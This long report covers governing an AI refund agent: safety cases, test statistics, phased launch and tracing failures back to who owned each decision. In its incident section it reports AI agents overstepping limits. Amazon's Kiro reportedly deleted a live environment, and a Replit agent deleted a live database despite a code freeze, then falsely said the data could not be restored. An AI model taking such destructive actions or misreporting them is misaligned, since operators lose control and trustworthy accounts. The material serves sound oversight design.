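Each difference should go to the owner of the relevant row, with a deadline. Excess permissions should be reduced to the written limit immediately, even if the chart looks out of date, because the owner can approve a wider limit later.

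People can also ignore the chart even when the settings match it. If the duty manager shares a password with the reviewers on a busy day, the nightly comparison won't detect it. But the decision records might show the duty manager approving 60 exceptions in an hour from three different computers.

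## Making the safety case for launch

When live permissions match the chart, the retailer knows it will get the arrangement it wrote down, but it still has to establish whether that arrangement is good enough to launch. It has test results for the agent, checks of the payment controls and figures on how many mistakes reviewers catch, but each covers only part of that question. A safety case combines them in an argument that other people can examine and challenge.

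*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification and the argument largely holds until someone changes the design. This argument is harder to make for an AI agent because its behaviour depends on its instructions and tools, developers discover some of its abilities only by testing it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the retailer.

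### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is the material that supports it, such as test results or logs, and the *argument* explains why that evidence is enough. The *context* is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold, including the system's version, users and workload. A *defeater* is a specific reason why the claim might be false or the evidence insufficient. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up, which a wind reading at ground level would not rule out.

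Lee, Zhu and colleagues distinguish several types of claim. The refund examples are invented.

| Type of claim | What it asserts | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose | The agent is acceptably safe for handling refunds |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as something else | The agent makes no more mistakes than the staff who used to handle these requests |
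| Constrained | The system is safe within stated conditions | The agent is acceptably safe for requests under £150 with no fraud flag and clear returns terms |
| Capability-limited | The system is safe because it cannot do a particular thing | The agent cannot send money to a different card |

A capability-limited claim can depend on an outside control or on the model's own behaviour. The payment service rejects a refund to a different card whatever the agent does, so tests of that service can support the claim in the last row. A claim that the agent would never attempt such a refund is much weaker, because a customer might persuade it to try.

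The paper also classifies arguments. A comparative argument compares the system with a baseline, while a risk-based one can compare an estimated risk with a threshold. A causal argument explains an earlier failure and shows that a fix removed its cause. A demonstrative argument shows that several controls together meet the requirements, and a capability-oriented one shows that a limit holds. A normative argument infers safety from compliance with a recognized standard. This would be a poor choice for the retailer, which could follow every recommendation in IMDA's framework and still let the agent decide refunds up to the wrong amount, because the framework sets no payment limits.

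Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claim a system is "no worse" than a baseline without establishing how good the baseline is or how many failures are acceptable. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after launch.

Their case study has a related weakness. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders, which are suppliers' bids for public contracts, with a language model. Nobody could establish the correct scores, so the researchers compared how consistently each pair of reviewers scored 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI reviewer and 3.0% with two humans, both below the 5% limit. If these figures count whole tenders, the difference is less than one tender. More importantly, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In the coat example, the agent and the reviewer agreed on a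 refusal because neither had the information about the extended returns period.

### Turning an assignment into a claim

"Reviewers decide refunds of £150 to £500" is an instruction, so nobody can test whether it is true. To make it a testable claim, the retailer has to state that reviewers with specified authority, information and time will decide these refunds acceptably. For example, it could claim that "reviewers who can stop any of these payments, see the returns terms that applied on the date of purchase, and have 12 minutes for each request will get no more than 1% of the decisions wrong." Each part of that claim can fail separately, so each needs its own test.

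| Part of the claim | Test | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A reviewer rejects a test refund, and the agent then tries to pay it | The payment goes through anyway |
| Information | Reviewers look for the terms that settle 20 past cases, using only their screen | The screen omits the extended returns period |
| Time | The team works through a full day's queue | Reviewers miss more mistakes in the afternoon |
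| Acceptable decisions | A panel decides the same cases without seeing the reviewers' answers | Too many decisions are wrong |

The same form works for an agent. Its authority comes from its operating limits, and its information comes from the records it can read. Time matters less, but the agent still has to answer before the deadline in the chart.

A company has to specify its human oversight and demonstrate that it works, even if it has tested the agent thoroughly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an AI developer's case for assuming that its oversight works.

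Cuneo and colleagues recommend recording the test method, pass mark, population, workload and version with each claim, along with how to treat uncertainty in the result. For reviewers, the workload is easy to forget. They also distinguish a missing control from one that exists but nobody has tested for this use. Having a good evaluation tool, for instance, is not evidence that the agent passed an evaluation.

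### A fragment of the refund agent's case

The retailer's top claim might be: "For the first three months, the agent and staff will decide refund requests under the current assignment without exceeding the risks the head of customer service has accepted." Its context is 1,000 requests a day, three reviewers on duty, working payment controls, and the tested versions of the model and instructions.

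The argument divides the requests by owner. All the entries below are invented.

| Owner | Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | With access to the order and returns terms, and able to pay only the original card, the agent will answer requests under £150 within an hour. No more than 3.5% of its decisions will be wrong, and no more than about one a day will fall outside its authority | A test on 3,000 past requests, plus tests of the payment service |
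| Person | With the full case and the power to pay or refuse, staff will decide exceptions, fraud flags and requests above £500 on time. A second member of staff would reach the same answer at least nine times in ten | Two people separately decide 100 past cases under the normal deadlines |
| Shared | When the agent proposes refunds of £150 to £500, reviewers with the authority, information and time described above will leave no more than 1% of decisions wrong | 60 planted errors, in a trial at the normal workload |

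For each sub-claim, the retailer then looks for reasons why it could be false.

| Owner | Defeater | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Past requests contain few attempts to deceive an agent | The fraud team attacks a test copy with false claims and hidden instructions | Tricks that fraudsters invent later |
| Agent | The instructions omit a returns policy | Staff who know the policies check the instructions against the published terms | Policies that change after launch |
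| Agent | One misreading affects hundreds of requests | An hourly payment cap, and a daily search for patterns | Losses before someone notices |
| Person | An exception never reaches the duty manager because the agent treats it as ordinary | Tests with known exceptions, and a flag for any mention of a death | Exceptions that the agent and the flag both miss |
| Person | A reviewer is ill and overdue cases overwhelm the duty manager | Two trained stand-ins | Several absences at once |
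| Shared | Reviewers take more care in the trial than they will three months later | Planted errors continue after launch | A decline between measurements |
| Shared | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones | Staff base them on the agent's actual mistakes | Mistakes nobody has seen yet |
| Shared | The screen and the agent have the same information missing | The screen takes returns terms directly from the retailer's records | Errors in those records |

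The missing exception is the most serious of these because it undermines the argument as well as a sub-claim. Even if the agent and the duty manager each decided their own cases well, the widow's request could still go to the wrong one.

Gohar and colleagues propose using a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the problem and how, where it applies, how serious it is, the limits of the response, the remaining risk and what should prompt another review. They also recommend keeping the arguments for and against, including challenges the team rejected, so that later reviewers don't have to rediscover them. They developed the cards from 46 papers and tried them on two systems, but have not yet studied whether other people find them useful. For refunds, the table above is probably detailed enough if each row has a name and date beside it.

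The tests should also include cases where the agent ought to stop. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, recommends testing what happens when authority is missing, sources conflict or policy is unclear. The retailer could remove the returns terms from some test cases. The agent would pass only if it escalated those cases, so even a correct guess would count as a failure.

### What 3,000 clean tests can support

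Suppose the agent handles 3,000 past requests under £150 without a *breach*, meaning a decision that takes effect outside the agent's authority, such as answering a case that belonged to the duty manager. The test results in this part are invented.

A clean test does not show that the breach rate is zero. If each request independently has a probability *p* of causing a breach, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

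(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Dividing three by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. When reviewers have no time for extra requests, the agent decides all 890 requests under £150 in a day. At a rate of 0.1%, that would mean about 0.9 breaches a day, or more than 300 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot establish that. One breach in the test would have raised the upper bound to about 0.16%, or 1.4 breaches a day.

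Stronger claims quickly become expensive to test.

| Claim about the agent's 890 daily requests | Tests needed, with no breaches |
|---|---|
| No more than one breach a day | About 2,700 |
| No more than one a week | About 18,700 |
| No more than one in 30 days | About 80,000 |

These figures assume that the test requests are independent and resemble live ones, so running 300 requests ten times each would not be equivalent to testing 3,000 different ones. IMDA does recommend repeated runs, but to see whether the agent gives consistent answers.

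Rare cases need a separate test. If one request in 100 is an exception, the 3,000 requests include only 30 exceptions, and no breaches in 30 gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on their breach rate. The retailer could collect another 300 exceptions, which would lower the bound to about 1% if the agent handled them all properly. Fraud is even harder to test because fraudsters choose their requests to defeat the agent, so a random sample of past requests doesn't represent them.

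Testers should try to break the limits placed on an agent. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, did this for an agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel's testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business. They compared the replies with those given to authorized users to see whether restricted information had leaked.

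The agent can also make wrong decisions while staying within its limits. If a panel disagreed with 75 of the 3,000 decisions, the error rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0% to 3.1%. That meets the 3.5% limit in the agent's sub-claim. The panel should also review what the agent tells customers. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included irrelevant personal details, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. Counting completed applications would not have revealed this.

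### What 60 planted errors can support

Suppose reviewers catch 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. The result only just supports that assumption, because the lower end of the interval is also about 80%.

Each day the agent proposes about 80 refunds of £150 to £500. If 2.5% of its proposals are wrong, reviewers will receive two mistakes a day. If they catch 80% of the mistakes, they will miss one every two or three days, and if they catch 95%, they will miss one every ten days. With the agent's error rate at the top of its range and the catch rate at the bottom, about 0.6% of decisions would be wrong (3.1% × 20%). This is below the 1% in the sub-claim.

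The average catch rate may hide a weakness on one type of error. Suppose ten of the 60 errors were refusals that ignored the extended returns period, and reviewers missed five of those but only one of the other 50. The overall catch rate would be 90%, even though reviewers missed half the errors like the one in the coat case. The retailer should fix the screen before launch and repeat that part of the trial with more cases, because ten are too few to measure the improvement. It also needs to keep measuring after launch, since reviewers' attention may fade as it did among Anthropic's testers.

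### Who accepts the remaining risk

The head of customer service is responsible for refunds, so they should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineer who ran the tests can report the error rate but has no authority to accept losses for the retailer. The head of engineering decides whether to accept the remaining risks in the payment controls and the choice of model.

A useful risk acceptance includes figures. With the invented results, the head of customer service would accept about 22 wrong decisions a day by the agent, which would cost roughly £600 a day if each lost the whole refund. They would also accept that the tests cannot rule out about one breach a day, and that reviewers may miss a mistaken proposal every two or three days. The acceptance should expire at the three-month review so that the agent does not keep running indefinitely on old evidence.

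Customers also bear some of this risk without having agreed to it, so the retailer needs to give them an easy way to contest a refusal before it can reasonably call the error rate acceptable. Cuneo and colleagues state that revenue and cost targets cannot override mandatory legal requirements. The head of customer service could therefore tolerate occasional mistakes about statutory rights, but no one has the authority to accept an instruction to ignore those rights.

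If the head of customer service has a bonus that depends on launching the agent, a director without that incentive should make the decision. That director could also decide whenever expected losses exceed an agreed amount.

### Launching in phases

A pre-launch test cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use, but a phased launch lets an organization collect more evidence while the agent's authority is still limited. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took this approach with coding agents. GovTech introduced Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026, after testing for problems such as hallucination and manipulation.

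In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems outside critical infrastructure. The agents could not use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to other tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging, developed a way to connect agents to approved tools, and had testers attack the new controls.

The second phase, which was beginning in mid-2026, extends access to developers in other government agencies, and then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech is adding tool connections gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

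GovTech also used the first phase to reduce approvals. Users can now let an agent run some commands in an isolated environment without asking. This is sensible if the isolation works, but it also moves decisions from people to the agent. At the retailer, a change like that would need its own claim and evidence. IMDA gives no incident or error rates for the rollout, so the example shows how to organize a phased launch but not how much harm it prevented.

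The retailer's launch could have four stages. The figures are invented.

| Stage | What the agent decides alone | Requests a day | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: staff decide while the agent makes test proposals | 0 | The safety case is complete and someone has accepted the remaining risk |
| 2 | One in ten requests under £50 | 80 | No breaches in 3,000 live requests |
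| 3 | All requests under £50 | 800 | No breaches in another 18,700 |
| 4 | Requests under £150 | Up to 890 | None: the normal three-month review applies |

Stage 2 would last at least 38 days and stage 3 just over three weeks. If the agent breaches a limit, the retailer stops the expansion, investigates, fixes the cause and restarts the count. The retailer should write these conditions down before stage 2 begins, because managers will find it harder to stop once customers are receiving faster refunds. The payment limits also have to change at each stage, or the agent will have authority that the evidence does not yet support.

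Live requests count as evidence only if someone would notice a breach. Cuneo and colleagues make the same point about an absence of incidents. Software can check every payment for the right card and amount, so evidence on those limits accumulates at 800 requests a day in stage 3. Staff have to look for wrongful refusals and missed exceptions, which software can't reliably recognize. If they have time to read only ten of the agent's decisions a day, reading 3,000 will take 300 days. The retailer should therefore use extra staff during the launch, or accept a weaker claim about the decisions that only a person can check.

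### Changes that reopen the case

*Accountable partial understanding* notes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. Agents weaken all three assumptions, so the paper recommends tracking the events that would invalidate the safety argument as well as the evidence that supports it.

IMDA suggests defining triggers for a review in advance. They can be technical, such as a new tool, or environmental, such as a change in the business. A decline in performance or a new regulation can also require a review. Cuneo and colleagues add changes in cost, scale and authority. For the refund agent, the triggers might be:

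| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Error and breach tests, and planted errors based on the new model's mistakes | Tests of the payment controls |
| Engineers edit the refund instructions | Error and breach tests for every class the edit could affect | The reviewers' workload trial |
| The agent gets a new tool or source of data | Attack, privacy and access tests | Tests of unchanged payment controls |
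| The agent gets a higher limit or a new decision class | Tests for the new requests, and a new acceptance of risk | Results for the existing classes |
| The retailer loses a reviewer or expects a busy season | Catch rates and delays at the new workload | The agent's error rate, if the types of request stay the same |
| The returns policy or the law changes | Checks of the instructions and the reviewers' screen | Tests of the original-card limit |
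| Complaints rise, or reviewers miss more planted errors | Whatever evidence supported the affected claim | Depends on the cause |

IMDA proposes a lighter review for minor changes and gives prompt refinements as an example. That could be dangerous for a refund agent, whose instructions contain the returns policy. Deleting one sentence of that policy could matter far more than a long edit to the tone of the agent's messages. The retailer should judge an edit by the decisions it could alter, and test the agent on the full set of past requests if it isn't sure.

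After a model update, the retailer can run the old and new versions on the same requests and examine the differences. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a comparative argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. This is usually easier than proving from scratch that the new version is acceptable, but small declines can accumulate over several updates. If each version made 0.3 percentage points more mistakes than the last and the retailer accepted each increase as minor, the error rate would rise from 2.5% to 4% after five updates. The retailer should therefore also compare every version with the original 3.5% limit.

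### Paperwork, bias and cost

On 2 September 2006, fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

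The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft classified the fatal fire risk as "Tolerable", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which draws on the Review's summary.

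In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the inquiry he led. The ministry had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in it, and about 40% of the risks were still open or without proper controls when the ministry signed it off. Haddon-Cave also criticizes safety cases in general for setting out to show that a system is safe instead of asking why it might not be. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* similarly criticizes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments about safety but do little to improve it.

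The same could happen to the retailer. A consultant could write 80 pages on the refund agent without speaking to a reviewer, and managers could take the report's length as a sign of care. Like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, the successful test of 3,000 requests might then discourage anyone from looking for the request that would fail.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and keeping them short, clear, proportionate and accessible. He also recommended that organizations write their own, with front-line staff playing a major part. He endorsed advice from safety researchers at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe. For these reasons, the retailer's top claim refers to accepted risks, and its reviewers should help write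 the defeaters.

The most direct way to counter confirmation bias is to have someone independent challenge the safety case, but appointing an adviser is not enough. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reports that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but also criticizes the ministry for failing to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit it. The retailer's challenger should have no stake in the launch date and should be given a test copy of the agent, the raw results and the authority to delay the launch. A member of the fraud team would be a good choice if they did not design the tests. The challenger should also watch reviewers at work, because audits of safety cases have often checked the paperwork without checking what people do.

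These replies are sensible, but they come from experience and judgement. Haddon-Cave draws on accident inquiries and does not compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues applied their approach to one system. It is therefore hard to say how much a safety case would reduce the retailer's mistakes.

Cost is a reasonable objection to safety cases for ordinary business uses. A company with 50 agents cannot spend months on each, and most of them could not hurt anyone the way a faulty aircraft can. The effort should depend on what the agent could do. Suppose a short safety case takes ten days of staff time and costs the retailer £1,200 (an invented figure). The refund agent's expected mistakes cost about that much in two days, so the safety case would not have to prevent many of them to pay for itself. If an agent's mistakes cost £5 a day, they would take 240 days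 to add up to £1,200.

That second agent might suggest replies that staff edit before sending. Its safety case could fit on half a page, with one claim, the name of the accountable person, a small test, two defeaters and a rule to reopen the case if anyone lets the agent send replies by itself.

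## Tracing a failure back to the assignment

Even with a good safety case, the refund agent will sometimes make a serious mistake. An investigator can then compare the decision record with the chart and rules in force at the time. The comparison should show which of three things needs fixing: the *assignment* (who was to decide, and under what rule), its *enforcement* (the permissions, screens and instructions that put it into effect) or its *performance* (what the owner did).

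### Five questions

The investigator asks these questions in order:

1. **Which decision went wrong?** Start from the harm and work back to the earliest decision that should have gone differently.
2. **Who owned it?** If the assignment named nobody, or named two people, the assignment is at fault.
3. **Did the owner in fact decide?** If the agent paid a refund that belonged to a reviewer, a control failed, which is a fault in enforcement.
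4. **Did the owner have the authority, information and time to decide well?** If the assignment never provided for them, the assignment is at fault. If it did but the live system fell short, the fault is in enforcement.
5. **Did the owner follow the rule?** If not, the fault is probably in performance. If the owner followed it and the result was still bad, the rule may need changing.

Leaving the last question until the end lets the investigator take into account what the reviewer lacked. Starting with it is tempting, because an investigator who already knows the outcome can nearly always find something the reviewer could have done better.

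In the case of the £300 coat, the agent proposed a refusal and the reviewer approved it, which led to the complaint. The reviewer owned the decision and had the authority to make it, but the summary on the screen did not mention the extended returns period. Nobody had required the screen to show the returns terms, so the fault was in the assignment. The retailer has since written a rule that requires this, so if the same thing happened now, the fault would be in enforcement.

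If the assignment was at fault, the investigator can ask the same five questions about the decision to adopt it. If the agent made a mistake in a class of decisions it owns, the investigator likewise asks who approved the agent's instructions and model version, and what they knew. The search can stop at a person who had the means to prevent the failure, or at a repair that would prevent the next one.

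Some mistakes involve no fault. The head of customer service accepted about 22 wrong decisions a day (an invented figure), so one wrong £20 refund needs correcting but not investigating. But if 15 of the day's 22 mistakes involve the same clause, someone should investigate.

### Six weak points in an assignment

Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* describes six *responsibility vulnerabilities*, conditions in which someone may fail to carry out a responsibility and the wider system may fail as a result. He wrote about organizations in general, and his "agents" include people and software. The refund examples below are invented.

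| Vulnerability | What it means | Refund example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No agent has responsibility for a critical task | Nobody decides whether to keep paying a customer whose refunds are adding up | Add a row to the chart with a named owner |
| Duplicated | Different agents each believe they hold the responsibility, and each acts on it | The agent and a reviewer both refund the same order | Name one owner, and lock a case while someone is working on it |
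| Uncommunicated | A role has the responsibility, but nobody has told the person in that role | A new deputy duty manager doesn't know that unlisted cases come to them | Have them confirm the duty before their first shift |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources for the responsibility | Reviewers must judge whether jewellery is real gold from a photograph | Give the decision to someone who can examine the item |
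| Overload | The holder lacks the resources to carry out all their responsibilities properly | A reviewer is ill and 40 overdue cases go to the duty manager | Call in a trained stand-in or reduce the work |
| Fragility | A critical responsibility has no backup holder | A supplier withdraws a model while the only person who can approve the new one is on leave | Name a deputy and test their login |

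Five of these are faults in the assignment. Failing to tell someone about their responsibility is a fault in enforcement, because the chart is right but the person who needs it has not received it.

Sommerville finds that responsibilities most often go unassigned when designers consider only what normally happens. He considers a duplicated responsibility merely inefficient if both holders understand it in the same way, and a source of inconsistent information if they don't. With payments, duplication can cause an overpayment even when both holders agree. If the agent and a reviewer both correctly decide that a customer should get £80, the customer may get £160.

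The 2007 Scottish elections were a real case of overload. Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, describe how machines counted the votes for the first time and passed unclear ballot papers to council staff. The staff could see only part of each paper, so they often couldn't tell whether a stray line was a vote or a fold. They passed many of these papers to the returning officers, who were in charge of the count. The officers' responsibilities had hardly changed from earlier elections, so a chart of who was responsible for what would have looked much the same. But their workload rose dramatically, and the count slowed down.

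Party officials at the same count had traditionally guarded against corruption by keeping their own rough tally of the votes. Only once counting had begun did they discover that the machines scanned papers too fast for anyone to follow. Reviewers can likewise discover, only after an agent is deployed, that it works too fast for them to check.

Sommerville also describes two problems with authority. A person may be responsible for a task without having authority over the people whose help they need, or may receive conflicting demands from their manager and from whoever oversees the task. In his example, hospital nurses had to update a database when a bed became free. They often did so late because patients needed attention, and sometimes they waited deliberately to keep a bed for someone awaiting a routine operation. The manager with authority over bed allocation could not simply order them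 to comply, because the nurses reported to a different director.

An investigator asking the fifth question would find that the nurses broke the rule. But even the hospital's administrators accepted that leaving room for clinical judgement was often the best way to balance patients' needs against administrative ones. When competent people regularly ignore a rule, the investigator should consider whether it conflicts with another of their duties before recording a fault in performance.

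### A £600 refund in five parts

Suppose a customer buys five £120 jackets in five separate orders and requests a refund for each on the same day, with a photograph of a split seam. The agent pays all five. A week later the fraud team notices that the five photographs show the same jacket. A single request for £600 would have gone to a reviewer, who would have consulted the fraud team. (The whole case is invented.)

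The agent had the authority to make each payment, since each was for less than £150, went to the original card and had no fraud flag. Each photograph was convincing by itself. The failure was that the agent kept paying this customer without anyone consciously deciding that it should.

The retailer had left decisions about cumulative totals to a person, but its chart has no row for them, so no particular person had the job. This is an unassigned responsibility, so the investigator can attribute the failure mainly to the assignment.

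The existing controls could not make up for this. The rule for shared decisions adds up requests on a single order, but these five requests were on five different orders. The £3,000 hourly cap applies to the total of all the agent's payments, and another £600 might not bring that total up to the cap. Reviewers check at most five of the day's 90 requests between £50 and £150. If the queue picks five at random, there is about a 75% chance that it misses all five of these requests. A reviewer who did get one would have seen earlier refunds on that order, but not the customer's other orders.

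The head of customer service is accountable for refunds in this band, so they owe an explanation. Whether they also deserve blame depends on what they knew. If the engineer who set up the payment caps had told them about the missing row, they knew enough to fix it. If the engineer noticed the missing row but had nobody to report it to, the retailer has found another responsibility that it hadn't assigned to anyone.

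The repair needs a new row, a control in the payment service and a named person to act on it. The retailer must also choose the total at which the agent stops:

| Limit per customer over 30 days | Refunds paid before a person looks | Lost to this customer |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | Four | £480 |
| £150 | One | £120 |

The lower limit saves more money here but will delay more honest customers. The retailer can count how many past customers would have reached each limit. On an average day, reviewers can take about five extra cases if they stop checking the £50 to £150 band. The payment service should add up refunds by card as well as by account, since a fraudster can open five accounts. Before relying on the control, the retailer can test it with five planted requests of £120.

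The same £600 loss could have come from a different fault:

| What the investigator finds | Where the fault is | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The duty manager owns customer totals, but the payment service never calculates them | Enforcement | Add the calculation and test it |
| The alert reached the duty manager with 60 others in the same hour | Assignment, because of overload | Raise the limit or share the work |
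| The duty manager had time and all five photographs, but approved without opening them | Performance | Find out why, then retrain or change the task |

### The AWS outage

Public accounts of incidents rarely include the assignment, so an outsider can only partly apply the five questions. One example is the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

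Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The outage affected one service for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Stack adds that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

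The two accounts disagree about what to blame but are largely compatible, because an agent can choose to delete a live system and a badly configured role can let it. If both accounts are right, the wrong decision was the deletion, and the excess permissions point to a fault in enforcement. The assignment may also have been at fault. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the tool's output did not get the approval that human work usually would, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

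A written assignment would have specified whether Kiro was allowed to delete a live environment, who had to approve the deletion, and who had to check the engineer's permissions. Calling the failure "user error" leaves the last point open, because someone other than the user may have configured the role. Investigators would still need logs to establish what happened during the outage, and they would have to judge separately whether deleting the environment was a sensible way to fix the original issue.

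The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the new requirement covers an agent's access. If the engineer who started the agent could also approve its changes, the review would add little.

Another incident, in Amazon's retail business, resembles the coat case. Amazon said in a March 2026 statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributes the incident to user error and says its systems let the error have a wider effect than it should have. The fourth question is a reason to look at the information too. Someone may have been assigned to keep the wiki page up to date and not done it, or the job may never have been assigned. Amazon updated its internal guidance, but naming an owner for each page would make another such error less likely.

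### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

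The assignment was clear enough. The agent had no authority to make changes during the freeze, and Lemkin had to approve anything it did. But he could express this only as an instruction. CPO Magazine reports that he told the agent at least a dozen times to hold the freeze, and that Replit seemed to have no way to make it do so. The main fault was therefore in enforcement, although the agent also performed badly.

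Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune reported that the company's changes included automatically separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes work whether or not the agent follows instructions, but users still have to check them because, according to Replit's documentation, an app may use a different database if its owner has added another connection.

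The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The agent also said it had panicked. Investigators should treat such an explanation with caution, since the agent had just been wrong about something Lemkin could check.

If Lemkin and Replit had agreed on an assignment beforehand, it would have settled which of them had to enforce a freeze. Lemkin could reasonably assume that the platform would obey a freeze, while Replit could have pointed out that it offered no such control. The assignment would not have explained why the agent ignored the instruction.

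In September 2026, Anthropic reported another enforcement failure, in which a misconfiguration left agents connected to the internet during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic also faulted the agents' behavior, so fixing the connection alone would not have fully solved the problem.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case from 2024 shows the limits of an internal assignment. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. This contradicted another page on the site, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

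Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) recounts that the tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Thompson (2024) reports damages of C$650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

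Someone probably made the wrong decision long before Moffatt's question, by publishing the chatbot's answer or failing to correct it. An assignment would have specified who had to update the chatbot when the fare policy changed. It might also have helped the airline's defence. Barry Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent by describing how it trained and tested the chatbot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature.

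The airline can use an internal chart to identify which of its staff should explain the mistake, but the customer's claim is against the airline. Barry Sookman later added that the chatbot had reportedly not been developed using AI, so the case also provides little evidence about AI.

### Hindsight and the last person involved

Five refund requests in one day look like an obvious warning once an investigator knows that the five jacket photographs were identical. Suppose 100 customers a month make five requests in a day, and two of those customers are cheating. A reviewer who saw only the five requests would have been right to think the customer was probably honest. Checking all 100 customers at £1 each could still be worthwhile, so it is reasonable to add the check without blaming anyone for its absence.

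To limit hindsight, the retailer can hide the outcome from reviewers. It can mix the decision record in with similar cases that ended well and ask several reviewers what they would have done. If four out of five would also have approved the request, the approval was a normal response to the information on the screen, and the retailer should change the information or the rule.

Hindsight also affects how people read the assignment. After the coat complaint, a manager might claim that "check the refusal" had always meant checking the extended returns period too. The investigator should use the version in force on that day and ask how staff had applied it in earlier cases.

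The reviewer is usually the last person to handle a decision and so the easiest to blame, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Sommerville offers a fairer test, under which someone who followed the procedure should not be blamed for a failure with an outside cause. The blame may instead belong to whoever designed the procedure or authorized its use. Someone who departed from the procedure without good reason should probably be blamed. Similarly, Lock and colleagues argue that a person cannot be accountable for not using the right equipment if it arrived too late, but may be if they had it all along.

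Assigning decisions before deployment does not guarantee fairness, because a company can write the assignment to protect its managers. If the assignment gives reviewers more work than they can do, an investigator can trace the fault back to it by asking whether they had enough time. But the investigator must be independent enough to reach that conclusion, particularly when the head of customer service wrote the assignment chart.

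The chart may also be wrong about how people work. Sommerville warns that people find their responsibilities hard to describe, that models of those responsibilities go out of date, and that many organizations prefer to hide who would take the blame. The investigator should therefore check the chart against what staff say about who normally made this kind of decision, and report any difference as a finding.

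### Finding the fault among many agents

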